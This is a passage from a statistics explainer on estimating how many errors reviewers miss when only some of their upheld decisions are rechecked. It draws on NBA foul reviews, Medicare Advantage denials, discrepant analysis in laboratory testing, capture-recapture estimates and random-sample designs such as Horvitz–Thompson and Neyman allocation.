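The 71% is also odd because it requires 74% of the unchecked patients with a positive scan to have heart disease, compared with 46% of those who had angiography. Among patients with a negative scan, the figures are 30% and 11%. Doctors would have had to send the healthier patients for an invasive procedure and leave the sicker ones unchecked. If instead having the disease doubled a patient's odds of angiography, the sensitivity would be 86%. The 95% interval doesn't help, because it is narrower than the Begg–Greenes interval even though the model assumes less.

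Recorded features can provide the missing information. If the analyst splits the table by age, there are twelve counts instead of six, and the model may need fewer than twelve parameters. This requires the analyst to assume that some effects are the same in both age groups, for instance that having the disease changes the odds of angiography equally for older and younger patients. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the disease status of patients who did not have angiography is unknown.

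This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Alonzo writes that investigators can test whether data are missing at random by testing whether the effect of D in the third regression is zero. De Groot and colleagues maintain that the available data don't allow such a test. Alonzo's test is valid if the rest of the model has the right form, but de Groot and colleagues are right that the data can't show that it does.

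In Bayesian versions of these methods, the analyst makes the added assumptions more explicit by giving each unknown, including k, a prior distribution that expresses which values are plausible before seeing the data. This produces a single interval that includes the uncertainty about k. An agency could base the prior on a survey of claimants, but without such evidence, the answer will largely reflect the prior the analyst chose.

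### Fouls that basketball referees miss

After close games, the National Basketball Association (NBA) reviews video of the last two minutes and any overtime, and publishes a verdict on every foul the referees called. It also gives verdicts on contacts the referees let go, but only those its reviewers consider material. Here, D = 1 means a true foul and T = 1 means the referee called a foul. The league rechecks every positive decision and a selection of the negative ones, as the benefits agency does when it audits all overturned flags and relies on appeals for the rest.

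*Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) analysed the reports on 223 games from the 2015–16 season. (This is Yang Zhou, not the Zhou of the selection ratio.) The league judged 591 calls correct and 47 incorrect. Among contacts without a call, it listed 170 missed fouls and 1,475 correct decisions.

The referees therefore called 591 of the 761 true fouls in the reports, or 78% (95% interval 74% to 81%). Any missed foul that the reviewers left out would lower this share, so the referees called at most 78% of true fouls by the league's own standard. This figure corresponds to the 81% at the top of the benefits agency's curve. Guan and Zhou point out that it is Kosinski and Barnhart's upper limit when every positive result is verified.

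The limit is valid only if the league reviewed every call. To test this, Guan and Zhou looked up the 1,021 non-technical fouls in the official log of these minutes and found all of them in the reports, with a few differences in how the two sources described them. An agency that wanted to use the same limit would need a similarly complete record of its overturned flags.

To go below the upper limit, Guan and Zhou use *completeness*, the share of missed fouls that the reviewers listed. With completeness κ, the share of true fouls called is

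591 / (591 + 170/κ)

If the reviewers listed 60% of the missed fouls, there were 283 missed fouls and the referees called 68% of all true fouls. If the reviewers listed only 40%, the referees called 58%. Completeness, κ, is easier to use than the selection ratio because we don't need to estimate how often reviewers list harmless contacts. For the benefits agency, κ is the share of wrongly flagged people who appeal, which is in the fourth column of the earlier table.

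Some evidence suggests that completeness was well below 100%. The reports on these games, played from October to January, list only 60% as many missed fouls per correct call as reports from February to April. If refereeing and grading standards stayed the same and the later reports were complete, the earlier ones listed about 60% of the missed fouls. But the referees may have become worse or the reviewers stricter, and Guan and Zhou say the reports can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

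The lower limit, that referees called just 2.4% of fouls, is of no practical use because it assumes that every close contact without a call was a foul. Guan and Zhou also consider a selection ratio of 1, which means that missed fouls are no more likely to be listed than harmless contacts that are similar according to a statistical model of refereeing. This implies that the referees called only 14% of true fouls and missed about 14 per game in these few minutes, which seems far too many. The league's reviewers watch video and look for noticeable plays, so they are probably much more likely to list a real foul than a harmless bump.

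Comparisons between groups need weaker assumptions, because the completeness of the list of errors matters only if it differs between the groups. Guan and Zhou looked at screens, in which an attacking player blocks a defender's path. For one type of illegal screen, the referees called 39 fouls and missed 29 that the league listed, so they called 57% of the known fouls. For all other fouls, they called 84%. After adjusting for how often referees call contacts of similar geometry, Guan and Zhou calculated that the gap would vanish if reviewers listed missed screen fouls 2.7 times as completely as other missed fouls (95% interval 1.5 to 5.1). Reviewers may check screens more closely, but they would have to check them much more closely to explain the gap.

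An agency could use the same calculation to compare two teams of caseworkers. Suppose the first team overturned 400 wrong flags and appeals revealed 50 that it had missed, while the second team overturned 240 and appeals revealed 100 that it had missed. The ratio of caught errors to those revealed by appeals is 8 for the first team and 2.4 for the second. The teams would be equally good only if people whose wrong flags were missed by the second team were 3.3 times as likely to appeal as those whose wrong flags were missed by the first. That is unlikely if both teams handle similar claims from similar people, so the agency can then conclude that the first team is better without knowing how many errors either team missed.

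### Appeals and a random sample in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance offers a rare chance to compare appeals with a random sample. Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. These plans require *prior authorization* for many services, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment in advance. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal.

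Neither source of figures is a study of an algorithm or the people who review its output. The only similarity between an insurer's refusal and an upheld flag is that both normally stand unless someone contests them.

In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of the standard prior authorization denials that people appealed, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. The US health department's Office of Inspector General used a random sample of denials in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Its experts examined 247 denials and estimated that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules (95% interval 9% to 19%).

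Selection by appeal probably explains much of the difference, but the two figures also describe different populations. KFF's figure, which is weighted by enrolment, covers six large insurers in 2025 and excludes urgent requests. The inspector general's figure covers 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019.

The definitions of a wrong denial differ as well. The inspector general's experts used the records that insurers supplied to decide whether the request met Medicare's rules. An insurer may overturn a denial for other reasons. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied, in which case the original denial could have been justified. Insurers also have an incentive to overturn denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if an insurer upholds a denial on appeal,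 the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's quality rating is hurt if that reviewer overturns the denial.

Figures for 2019 suggest that the definition of a wrong denial matters a good deal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that people appealed 7.5% of denials that year and that insurers overturned more than 80% of those at least in part. Overturned denials were therefore at least 6% of all denials. The inspector general estimated that only 2.8% of denials were both contrary to Medicare's rules and reversed within three months. Perhaps half of the overturned denials were therefore not wrong by the inspector general's definition, although the two sources cover different insurers and periods.

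An overturn rate also depends on how many people appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers overturned 95% of the denials that people appealed, which the inspector general took as a reason for concern about the denials that nobody appealed. KFF sets this beside the inspector general's results for two more expensive kinds of care:

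| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned denials as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice as high as for the other two, but the share of all denials known to have been reversed, shown in the last column as the product of the first two, is much more even. For skilled nursing, that leaves 83% of denials, including the 82% that nobody appealed, which might be nearly all justified or nearly all wrong.

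The 2019 figures allow a rough estimate of the selection ratio, k. Of all denials, 13.3% were wrong and 2.8% were both wrong and reversed, so about a fifth of wrong denials were reversed. Most of these reversals followed an appeal, and insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, so people appealed about 21% of wrong denials. They appealed 7.5% of all denials, which implies a rate of about 5% for justified denials and a k of about 4. However, the sample contained few reversed denials, and the uncertainty in the 2.8% alone would allow a k from about 1.5 to 20. At the benefits agency, that range corresponds to a sensitivity between 24% and 77%.

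## When no upheld decision is checked

Some agencies audit their overrides and nothing else. If the benefits agency did this, the second row of its table would contain only a total:

| | Rechecked, wrong flag | Rechecked, correct flag | Not rechecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 640 | 160 | 0 | 800 |
| Upheld | 0 | 0 | 9,200 | 9,200 |

No correction can recover the reviewers' sensitivity from this table. Let m be the number of missed errors among the upheld flags. Then

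sensitivity = 640/(640 + m)

specificity = (9,200 − m)/(9,360 − m)

The audit would give the same counts (640, 160 and 9,200) for any m from 0 to 9,200, so the sensitivity could be anything from 7% to 100%. Auditing more overrides would not narrow this range. The Begg–Greenes formula and weighting fail for every upheld flag, as they did for the self-employed people whose files nobody reopened. The selection ratio k does not help either, because there are no observed odds for it to adjust.

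Specificity is much less of a problem, since it stays above 96% even if half of the upheld flags are wrong. This is because 160 mistaken overrides are few compared with thousands of correct flags. The agency can fairly claim that its reviewers seldom overturn a correct flag, but it doesn't know how many wrong flags they uphold.

### Discrepant analysis in microbiology

Microbiologists created a similar gap in their data with *discrepant analysis*, a method meant to allow for the possibility that a new laboratory test is better than the established one. When a new test detects an infection that the old one misses, a direct comparison counts the result as a false positive. In discrepant analysis, the laboratory runs both tests on every specimen and uses a third, confirmatory test only where the first two disagree (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant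 analysis*).

Many researchers used discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. Hadgu criticised it in the *Lancet* in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), and in the title of a 1999 article he called it "a biased and an unscientific method". The new test's result helps to decide which specimens get a third test, and the analyst assumes that the first two tests are right whenever they agree.

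The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, also advises against it. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) has an invented example of 220 people, in which the truth about everyone is known:

| New test | Old method | People | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
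| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A laboratory that used discrepant analysis would learn the truth only about the nine people in the two middle rows. The new test is right about eight of them. The analyst replaces the old method's result with the confirmed one for those nine and leaves the other 211 results unchanged. In the revised table, the new test detects 45 of 46 infections, a sensitivity of 98%. Its true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%. It missed seven infected people, but the old method also missed six of them, so nobody checked those six again.

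The revision raises the agreement between the two columns from 95.9% to 99.5%. It can never lower the agreement, because it can only turn disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that even a coin toss in place of the confirmatory test would improve the figure. On average, a coin toss would raise it to about 98%.

The practice continues. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 disagreements, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved to 95.3%". The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements, but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

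### Audits of overrides

An audit of overrides is discrepant analysis, with the algorithm as the old test and the reviewer as the new one. An expert checks the file only when the two disagree, which happens when the reviewer overturns a flag. If the agency counts every upheld flag as correct, it will report a sensitivity of 640/640, or 100%, and a specificity of 9,200/9,360, or 98%. This method produces the 100% regardless of how many wrong flags the reviewers missed. A reviewer who overturned a single wrong flag and approved the other 9,999 without reading them would get 100% on both measures.

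Sending disagreements to a third person doesn't solve this. The *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested specimens on which two respiratory tests disagreed and took the majority result of the three tests as the standard. When the first two tests agree, they already form a majority, so a third result could not change the verdict. Similarly, a third caseworker who serves only as a tie-breaker can't correct wrong flags that the algorithm and the first reviewer both accept.

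An audit of overrides still measures exactly the net number of errors that review removes. When a reviewer upholds a flag, the outcome is the same as it would have been without a review, so only overrides make a difference. They corrected 640 wrong flags and wrongly cleared 160 correct ones. Review therefore reduced wrong outcomes by 480, however many errors the reviewers missed.

The agency still can't tell whether 480 fewer wrong outcomes is a large reduction relative to the total. If reviewers missed 460 errors, review cut wrong outcomes from 1,100 to 620, or by 44%. If they missed 5,000, it cut wrong outcomes from 5,640 to 5,160, or by 9%.

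### Comparing two teams on the same flags

The agency can learn more if a second team reviews all 10,000 flags without seeing the first team's decisions, and experts recheck every flag that either team overturns. Suppose the second team overturns 720 flags, 600 of them wrong. If N is the unknown total number of wrong flags, the two sensitivities are 640/N and 600/N. The *relative sensitivity* is

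(640/N)/(600/N) = 640/600 = 1.07

and N cancels. The first team catches 7% more wrong flags than the second, whatever the total.

Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues published this method in 1987 so that investigators could compare two screening tests without biopsying people who were negative on both. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) developed a regression version, which can show whether the ratio of the tests' sensitivities varies with factors such as the patient's race or the grade of the tumour. They compare the method to a case–control study, which can show that one group has twice the risk of another but not what either group's risk is. Likewise, a ratio of 1.07 fits sensitivities of 64% and 60%, or of 6.4% and 6%.

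The ratio for mistaken overrides works the same way. The first team overturned 160 correct flags and the second 120, a ratio of 1.33. The first team caught 40 more wrong flags than the second but also cleared 40 more people who had been flagged correctly. Which team is better depends on how the agency weighs the two kinds of error.

The ratio is also subject to chance. Suppose both teams caught the same 400 wrong flags, so the first team alone caught 240 and the second alone caught 200. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is (240 + 200)/(640 × 600), which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 1.00 to 1.14, so the teams could be equally good.

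For this comparison, both teams have to review every flag, and experts have to recheck all the overrides by the same standard. The agency can test whether the experts apply the same standard by giving them some files twice, with the team's name removed, and comparing their verdicts. The teams' mistakes don't have to be unrelated.

To save the work of reviewing everything twice, a study can divide the flags between the teams at random and compare how many wrong flags each finds. This works if the two groups of flags contain about the same number of wrong ones, but random assignment doesn't guarantee that if some cases drop out afterwards. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) gives the example of a cervical cancer trial in which women either took their own sample or had a clinician take it. More women withdrew from the clinician group, and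 those who withdrew may have had a higher risk of disease.

Their solution requires giving each test to the people who tested positive on the other. Suppose the first team's pile contains 1,100 wrong flags, of which it finds 640, and the second team's pile contains 550, of which it finds 300. The ratio of 640 to 300 would make the first team look more than twice as good. The teams then exchange the flags they overturned. The second team catches 400 of the first team's 640 wrong flags (62.5%), and the first catches 200 of the second team's 300 (66.7%). Dividing 66.7% by 62.5% gives 1.07 again.

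In this version, the piles can contain different numbers of wrong flags, but each team must do equally well on either pile, and the order in which the teams review a flag must not matter. The agency can check whether the piles contain similar types of claim. It should also mix the exchanged flags with ordinary ones, because a team that knew another team had overturned a flag would be more inclined to overturn it too.

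### Estimating the total from the overlap

The two teams together found 840 different wrong flags (640 + 600 − 400), so the first team's sensitivity can't be higher than 640/840, or 76%. To estimate the sensitivity itself, the agency needs to know how many wrong flags both teams missed.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Goldberg and Wittes applied this method, *capture–recapture*, to medical screening in 1978. The second team caught 400 of the 640 wrong flags that the first team had found, or 62.5%. If it caught the same share of all wrong flags, its 600 are 62.5% of the total, so

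N = (640 × 600)/400 = 960

The first team estimates that there are 960 wrong flags, but the true total is 1,100. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore too high, at 640/960, or 67%, compared with a true value of 58%. Chance doesn't explain the gap between the totals, since the usual 95% interval for the estimate runs only from 927 to 993.

The method assumes that a wrong flag caught by one team is no more likely than any other to be caught by the other team. In practice, some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose 500 of the 1,100 wrong flags are easy and 600 are hard:

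| | Wrong flags | First team catches | Second team catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Hard | 600 | 240 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 1,100 | 640 | 600 | 400 |

Within each row, the teams' successes are unrelated, so the formula gives the correct totals of 500 (400 × 400/320) and 600 (240 × 200/80). In the combined data, the flags that the first team caught are mostly easy ones, so the second team does better on them than on wrong flags in general. The agency will therefore underestimate the total unless it has recorded what makes a flag hard, such as self-employment, and can add up separate estimates for each group.

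The size of the error depends on how strongly the teams' successes are associated. Let θ be the odds that the second team catches a wrong flag the first team caught, divided by the odds for one the first team missed. Then

N = 840 + θ × (240 × 200)/400 = 840 + 120θ

With θ = 1, the estimated total is 960 wrong flags. The true total of 1,100 corresponds to a θ of about 2.2, and a θ of 5 would give a total of 1,440 and a sensitivity of 44%. If the teams specialised in different kinds of error, θ would be below 1 and capture–recapture would overestimate the total.

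The agency can't estimate θ from the wrong flags alone, because it has only three counts (400, 240 and 200) and needs all three to estimate the total and the two sensitivities. The mistaken overrides offer some evidence about θ, though. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) allows the tests to be associated but assumes that the association is equally strong in diseased and healthy people.

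Of about 8,900 correct flags, the first team wrongly overturned 160 and the second 120. If those mistakes were unrelated, the teams would share about two. Five shared mistakes would imply a θ of about 2.4 and, if the same θ applies to wrong flags, a total of 1,129. That is close to the truth, but four shared mistakes would give a total of 1,070 and six would give 1,190. There is also no strong reason to expect the two associations to be equal, since a file that makes a correct flag look wrong may have little in common with one that hides an error.

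A more direct test is to plant some flags that the agency knows are wrong and see whether the two teams miss the same ones. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because the agency doesn't know what its reviewers are missing. Adding a third team would give more counts and could reveal some dependence, but no number of teams will reveal errors that everyone misses.

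### Using an outside estimate of how many flags are wrong

The remaining possibility is to get the total from somewhere else. Bayes' theorem gives

sensitivity = P(D = 1 | T = 1) × P(T = 1) / P(D = 1)

The audit of overrides supplies the first two terms, 80% and 8%. If an outside estimate of the share of wrong flags is 11%, the sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.08/0.11, or 58%. Arifin and Yusof describe a Bayesian version by Hajivandi and colleagues for studies that verify no negatives. This version uses a range of plausible values for how common the disease is, so the result reflects the uncertainty in that figure.

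The answer is sensitive to the outside estimate:

| Share of flags that are wrong | Missed errors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 160 | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 360 | 64% | 98% |
| 11% | 460 | 58% | 98% |
| 12% | 560 | 53% | 98% |
| 14% | 760 | 46% | 98% |

An estimate of the error rate that is three points too low raises the calculated sensitivity by 22 points, while one that is three points too high lowers it by 12. The estimate affects the number of missed errors even more, because the 640 known errors are subtracted from the total. Lowering the estimate from 11% to 10% reduces the total by about a tenth but the number of missed errors by more than a fifth.

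The agency might take the share of flags that are wrong from the developer's validation study, another agency or an earlier year. In each case, it must assume that the source's flags were wrong as often as this year's, by the same definition of wrong. Suppose an update to the algorithm has since reduced the share from 11% to 8%. Reviewers who still catch 58% of wrong flags will now find about 465 of the 800. If the agency divides by the old total of 1,100, it will report a sensitivity of 42% and wrongly conclude that its reviewers have got worse.

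The audit of overrides can show that an outside figure is too low, but not that it is too high. The experts have already confirmed 640 wrong flags, so the share of wrong flags must be at least 6.4%, and the second team's work raises that minimum to 8.4%. The agency can repeat the check for each type of claim. If the outside figure implies 50 wrong flags among self-employed people and the experts have already found 70, the figure is too low for that group.

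The best source would be a random sample of the agency's own flags from the same year, checked by experts regardless of what the reviewers decided. If 55 of 500 such flags were wrong, the estimated share would be 11% and the 95% interval for the sensitivity would run from 47% to 78%. Rechecking 500 upheld flags instead gave the agency a narrower interval, 49% to 68%, because none of the rechecked flags were ones the reviewers had already overturned.

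## Checking a random sample of upheld decisions

When experts choose 500 of the 9,200 upheld flags by lottery, the agency no longer has to guess why some files got a recheck and others didn't. Every upheld flag has the same chance, whether it is wrong or correct, and whatever the claimant, the supervisor or the auditor thinks of it:

P(V = 1 | T = 0, X, D) = 500/9,200

The right-hand side doesn't contain D, so the data are missing at random. This would be an assumption if appeals or hunches determined which decisions were checked, but here it follows from the random draw, which also makes the selection ratio k equal to 1.

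A case's *inclusion probability* is its chance of being drawn in the lottery. It can differ between groups, so the agency may draw one in four large-debt flags and one in forty small-debt flags. But the agency has to set the chances itself, write them down, and make sure none is zero.

Medical researchers call this a two-phase or two-stage design. Everyone takes the index test in the first phase. In the second, everyone who tested positive and a random sample of those who tested negative get the reference standard. Van Damme, Trevisan and colleagues (2021), in *Trial Design for a Diagnostic Accuracy Study of a Point-of-Care Test*, call it the design of choice when a disease is rare and the reference standard is expensive or invasive.

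Cronin and Vickers suggest the same remedy for the failures they found in the statistical corrections, but they see two difficulties. Investigators may not know in advance how large a sample they need to find enough missed cases, and healthy people would undergo unnecessary procedures. The second difficulty is much smaller for an agency, because rereading a file takes an expert's time but doesn't injure the claimant.

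### From 25 errors to an interval

The standard estimate for such a sample is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of flag i, then

estimated missed errors = Σ Dᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the upheld flags that the experts rechecked. A wrong flag enters the sample with chance πᵢ and counts as 1/πᵢ when it does, so on average it counts as exactly one. This is the weighting formula again, except that the agency knows πᵢ and doesn't have to estimate it from a model that might be wrong. In the running example, each of the 25 missed errors counts as 9,200/500 = 18.4, which gives the same 460 as before.

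Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give the variance for this design. Write n₀ for the number of upheld flags (9,200), v₀ for the number rechecked (500) and p for the share of those that are wrong (5%). Then

variance of the estimated missed errors = n₀² × (1 − v₀/n₀) × p(1 − p)/(v₀ − 1)

The square root is about 87, so the 95% interval for missed errors runs from about 289 to 631. The factor 1 − v₀/n₀ is the *finite-population correction*. It accounts for the experts drawing files from a limited pile without drawing the same one twice. If they rechecked half the pile, the factor would halve the variance, and if they rechecked all of it, the variance would be zero. With 500 files out of 9,200, it narrows the interval by only about 3%.

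For sensitivity, Tang and colleagues calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. The odds of sensitivity are 640/460, and the standard error of their logarithm is 87/460, or 0.19. The 95% interval for the log odds is therefore 0.33 ± 0.37, which converts back to a sensitivity of 58% with an interval of 49% to 67%.

The Begg–Greenes interval was slightly wider, at 49% to 68%, mainly because it treats the 10,000 flags as a sample from a larger set of possible flags. The new interval describes only the flags reviewers decided in the year in question, so it better suits an agency that wants to know how many errors reviewers missed that year.

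Before anyone opens a file, the agency can use the same formula to decide how many to recheck. If 5% of upheld flags are wrong, it can expect these results:

| Upheld flags rechecked | Missed errors expected in the sample | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 6 | 39% to 75% |
| 250 | 12 or 13 | 45% to 70% |
| 500 | 25 | 49% to 67% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 52% to 64% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 54% to 62% |

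The 5% is a guess at this stage. Tang and colleagues get theirs by adding up the algorithm's predicted probabilities for the patients it didn't flag. An agency without such scores could start with a small random batch and then choose the final number.

### The design tested on health records

Tang and colleagues developed their method for programs that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Such a program may flag a few hundred patients and leave thousands unflagged. Researchers often have clinicians read the charts of all the flagged patients but few or none of the others.

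They first simulated groups of 3,000 patients in 162 scenarios, which varied the prevalence of the disease, the accuracy of the program and the number of unflagged charts in the sample (150, 275 or 400). They ran each scenario 2,000 times and compared the estimates with the true values in the simulation. Estimates from the checked patients alone were on average 0.129 too high for sensitivity and 0.381 too low for specificity, so a true specificity of 95% could have looked like 57%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate had an average error of almost zero for specificity and was less than 0.005 too high for sensitivity. The 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value in 96% of runs.

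The small remaining error in sensitivity arises because the calculation divides by a total that includes the estimated number of missed errors. If the benefits agency underestimates its missed errors by 100, it gets a sensitivity of 64%, which is 5.8 points too high, while overestimating them by 100 gives 53%, which is only 4.8 points too low. Sensitivity is therefore slightly too high on average, even when the overestimates and underestimates of missed errors balance out.

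The second test used real patients and RECUR, an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence from diagnosis codes, procedures and treatments. Four members of the team read the records of all 3,336 eligible patients at Duke, so the team could draw small samples and compare each sample's estimate with the result from the full set. Of the 2,503 patients with enough follow-up to assess recurrence within three years, 108 had a recurrence. The algorithm detected 63% of these recurrences. The other 40 were among the nearly 2,400 patients it had not flagged.

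Tang and colleagues drew a random 125 of the unflagged patients, calculated sensitivity, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 66%, close to the true 63%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from about 45% to 87%. On average, a sample of that size contains two of the missed recurrences, and each counts as 19 in the estimate. A team that found one would report a sensitivity of 78%, and a team that found three would report 54%. For recurrence within four years, samples of 150 gave a range of 49% to 94% around a true value of 65%, and for recurrence within five years, samples of 175 gave a range of 56% to 85% around a true value of 68%.

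The individual intervals for sensitivity contained the true value in at least 97% of the draws, but at four years the intervals for specificity did so in only 90%. Random sampling removed the bias, but 125 charts were too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The benefits agency can estimate sensitivity more precisely because its sample contains 25 missed errors.

Tang and colleagues also simulated selection that was not quite random, in which the odds of a check were 1.2 times as high for diseased patients as for healthy ones with similar risk scores. Estimates of sensitivity fell, and fewer of the intervals contained the true value. At the benefits agency, a selection ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate of missed errors from 460 to about 547 and lower estimated sensitivity from 58% to 54%. Experts could produce such a ratio without noticing, for instance by replacing a few dull files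 in the sample with suspicious-looking ones.

### Sending more rechecks where errors are likely

A simple lottery spends most of its rechecks on files with nothing wrong in them. If the agency can tell which files are riskier, it can draw more of those and still use the Horvitz–Thompson formula. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of rechecks between groups so that the estimated total is as precise as possible. The number of rechecks in group g should be proportional to

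n_g × √[p_g(1 − p_g)]

where n_g is the number of flags in the group and p_g is the share that are wrong. Large groups get more rechecks, and so do groups in which the experts are less sure what they will find.

In the earlier example with 1,200 large debts (15% wrong) and 8,000 small ones (3.5% wrong), auditors put 300 of their 500 rechecks into large debts. The formula would have given large debts only 113:

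| Large-debt flags rechecked | Small-debt flags rechecked | Margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (the auditors' choice) | 200 | 10.9 points |
| About 65 (a simple lottery) | About 435 | 9.0 points |
| 113 (Neyman allocation) | 387 | 8.5 points |

The auditors' choice measures missed errors less precisely than a simple lottery, even though it finds twice as many wrong flags (52 instead of 25). Most of the missed errors concern small debts, but only 200 rechecks cover those debts, so each wrong flag found among them counts as 40. Finding five or nine instead of seven would change the estimated total by 80. An office that wants to correct as many errors as possible has good reason to concentrate on the risky files, but it should concentrate on them less if it wants to measure its reviewers.

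The formula requires the error shares, which nobody knows beforehand. Tang and colleagues therefore begin with a random pilot of 75 charts. They sort the unflagged patients into five bands by the algorithm's risk score, estimate the share of missed cases in each band, and calculate how much Neyman allocation would reduce the variance. They switch to Neyman allocation only if the variance under simple random sampling would be more than 1.10 times as large. Otherwise they draw the remaining charts by simple random sampling.

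The risk-guided procedure hardly helped in the breast cancer data. The rule switched to Neyman allocation in 12% of draws for the three-year outcome and 46% for the five-year outcome. The typical error in sensitivity was 13.7 percentage points with the procedure and 13.6 with a simple lottery at three years, and 8.2 and 8.0 at five years. The procedure was slightly better only at four years, with an error of 10.8 points compared with 11.1 for the lottery.

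Even if the team had known every patient's true condition when it divided up the charts, the intervals would have been only 4% to 10% narrower. The pilot also gave poor guidance, since 75 charts contain on average about one missed recurrence within three years, too few to show much about how the five bands differ. In the simulations, the procedure reduced the typical error by about 4% when missed cases were strongly concentrated in the higher bands.

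If the agency had a much better score, one that could identify 1,000 upheld flags containing 400 of the 460 missed errors, Neyman allocation would cut the margin of error from 9.0 points to 5.2. Until an agency has evidence that its score is about that good, a simple lottery is easier to run and nearly as precise.

Appeals can also reduce the margin of error. Suppose the 500 appeals in the earlier example, which revealed 150 missed errors, come from the same 9,200 upheld flags. Experts decide every appeal anyway, so the agency can treat the appeals as a separate group with an inclusion probability of 1 and draw its 500 random files from the other 8,700 flags. If those 8,700 contain the remaining 310 missed errors, the margin of error falls to 7.3 points. The agency has to wait until the deadline for appeals has passed before it draws the sample, so that it knows which group each flag belongs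 to.

### When the sample contains no missed error

If the experts find no wrong flags among the 500, the formulas give a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty. The agency should report an upper limit on the missed errors instead.

If a share p of upheld flags is wrong, the chance that 500 random ones are all correct is about (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/500, or 0.6%. By the *rule of three*, after n random checks without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Among 9,200 upheld flags, 0.6% is about 55. After 500 checks without an error, the agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that reviewers missed at most about 55 wrong flags. Since reviewers overturned 640, they caught at least about 92% of the wrong flags.

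An exact calculation that accounts for the limited number of upheld decisions gives 53. Tang and colleagues use a stricter version that gives 65. It sets the chance of a sample with no errors at 2.5% instead of 5%, to match the upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval. This choice matters less than the sample size. With no errors in 20 rechecks, there could still be about 1,280 missed errors, and the sensitivity could be as low as 33%. To support a claim that reviewers catch 95% of wrong flags, the agency would need roughly 800 rechecks without an error.

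Measuring very good reviewers therefore takes a large sample. If only one upheld flag in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain no missed error 61% of the time. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar limit for measuring the gap between an AI model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. No method can detect such a gap until the number of checked answers multiplied by the error rate reaches about 1.

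### Biopsies for men with normal PSA

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial aimed to recheck all the negatives, so the intended inclusion probability was 1. It enrolled 18,882 men with a PSA of 3.0 ng/ml or less to test whether a drug could prevent prostate cancer. For seven years, doctors recommended biopsies only to men with a high PSA reading or an abnormal rectal examination. They then recommended one to every man without a cancer diagnosis.

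In the placebo group, 2,950 men with no history of a high PSA reading or an abnormal examination had this final biopsy, and 449 of them (15.2%) had cancer. Even among men with a PSA of 0.5 or below, 6.6% had cancer, so doctors could not rule it out at any reading. The share rose steadily to 26.9% of men with a PSA between 3.1 and 4.0.

About one in six of the eligible men didn't have the final biopsy, and their reasons may have been related to their health. But 83% did have it, which limits the possible error. If none of the 618 men without a biopsy had cancer, the share with cancer would still be 12.6%, and if all of them did, it would be 29.9%. The later analysis that gave PSA a sensitivity of 20.5% covers a broader group. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* reports that only 65% of its 8,575 men had at least one biopsy, so its estimate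 depends more heavily on the assumption that the others were similar to those who did.

Of the 449 cancers, 67 were high-grade, the more dangerous kind, but a count gives all 449 the same weight. A count of missed errors does the same for overpayment notices of £20 and £5,000. Experts who recheck upheld flags can easily record the amount of each error, and the agency can then estimate the money wrongly claimed by replacing Dᵢ with that amount in the same formula.

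### Every fifth negative in a Zambian district

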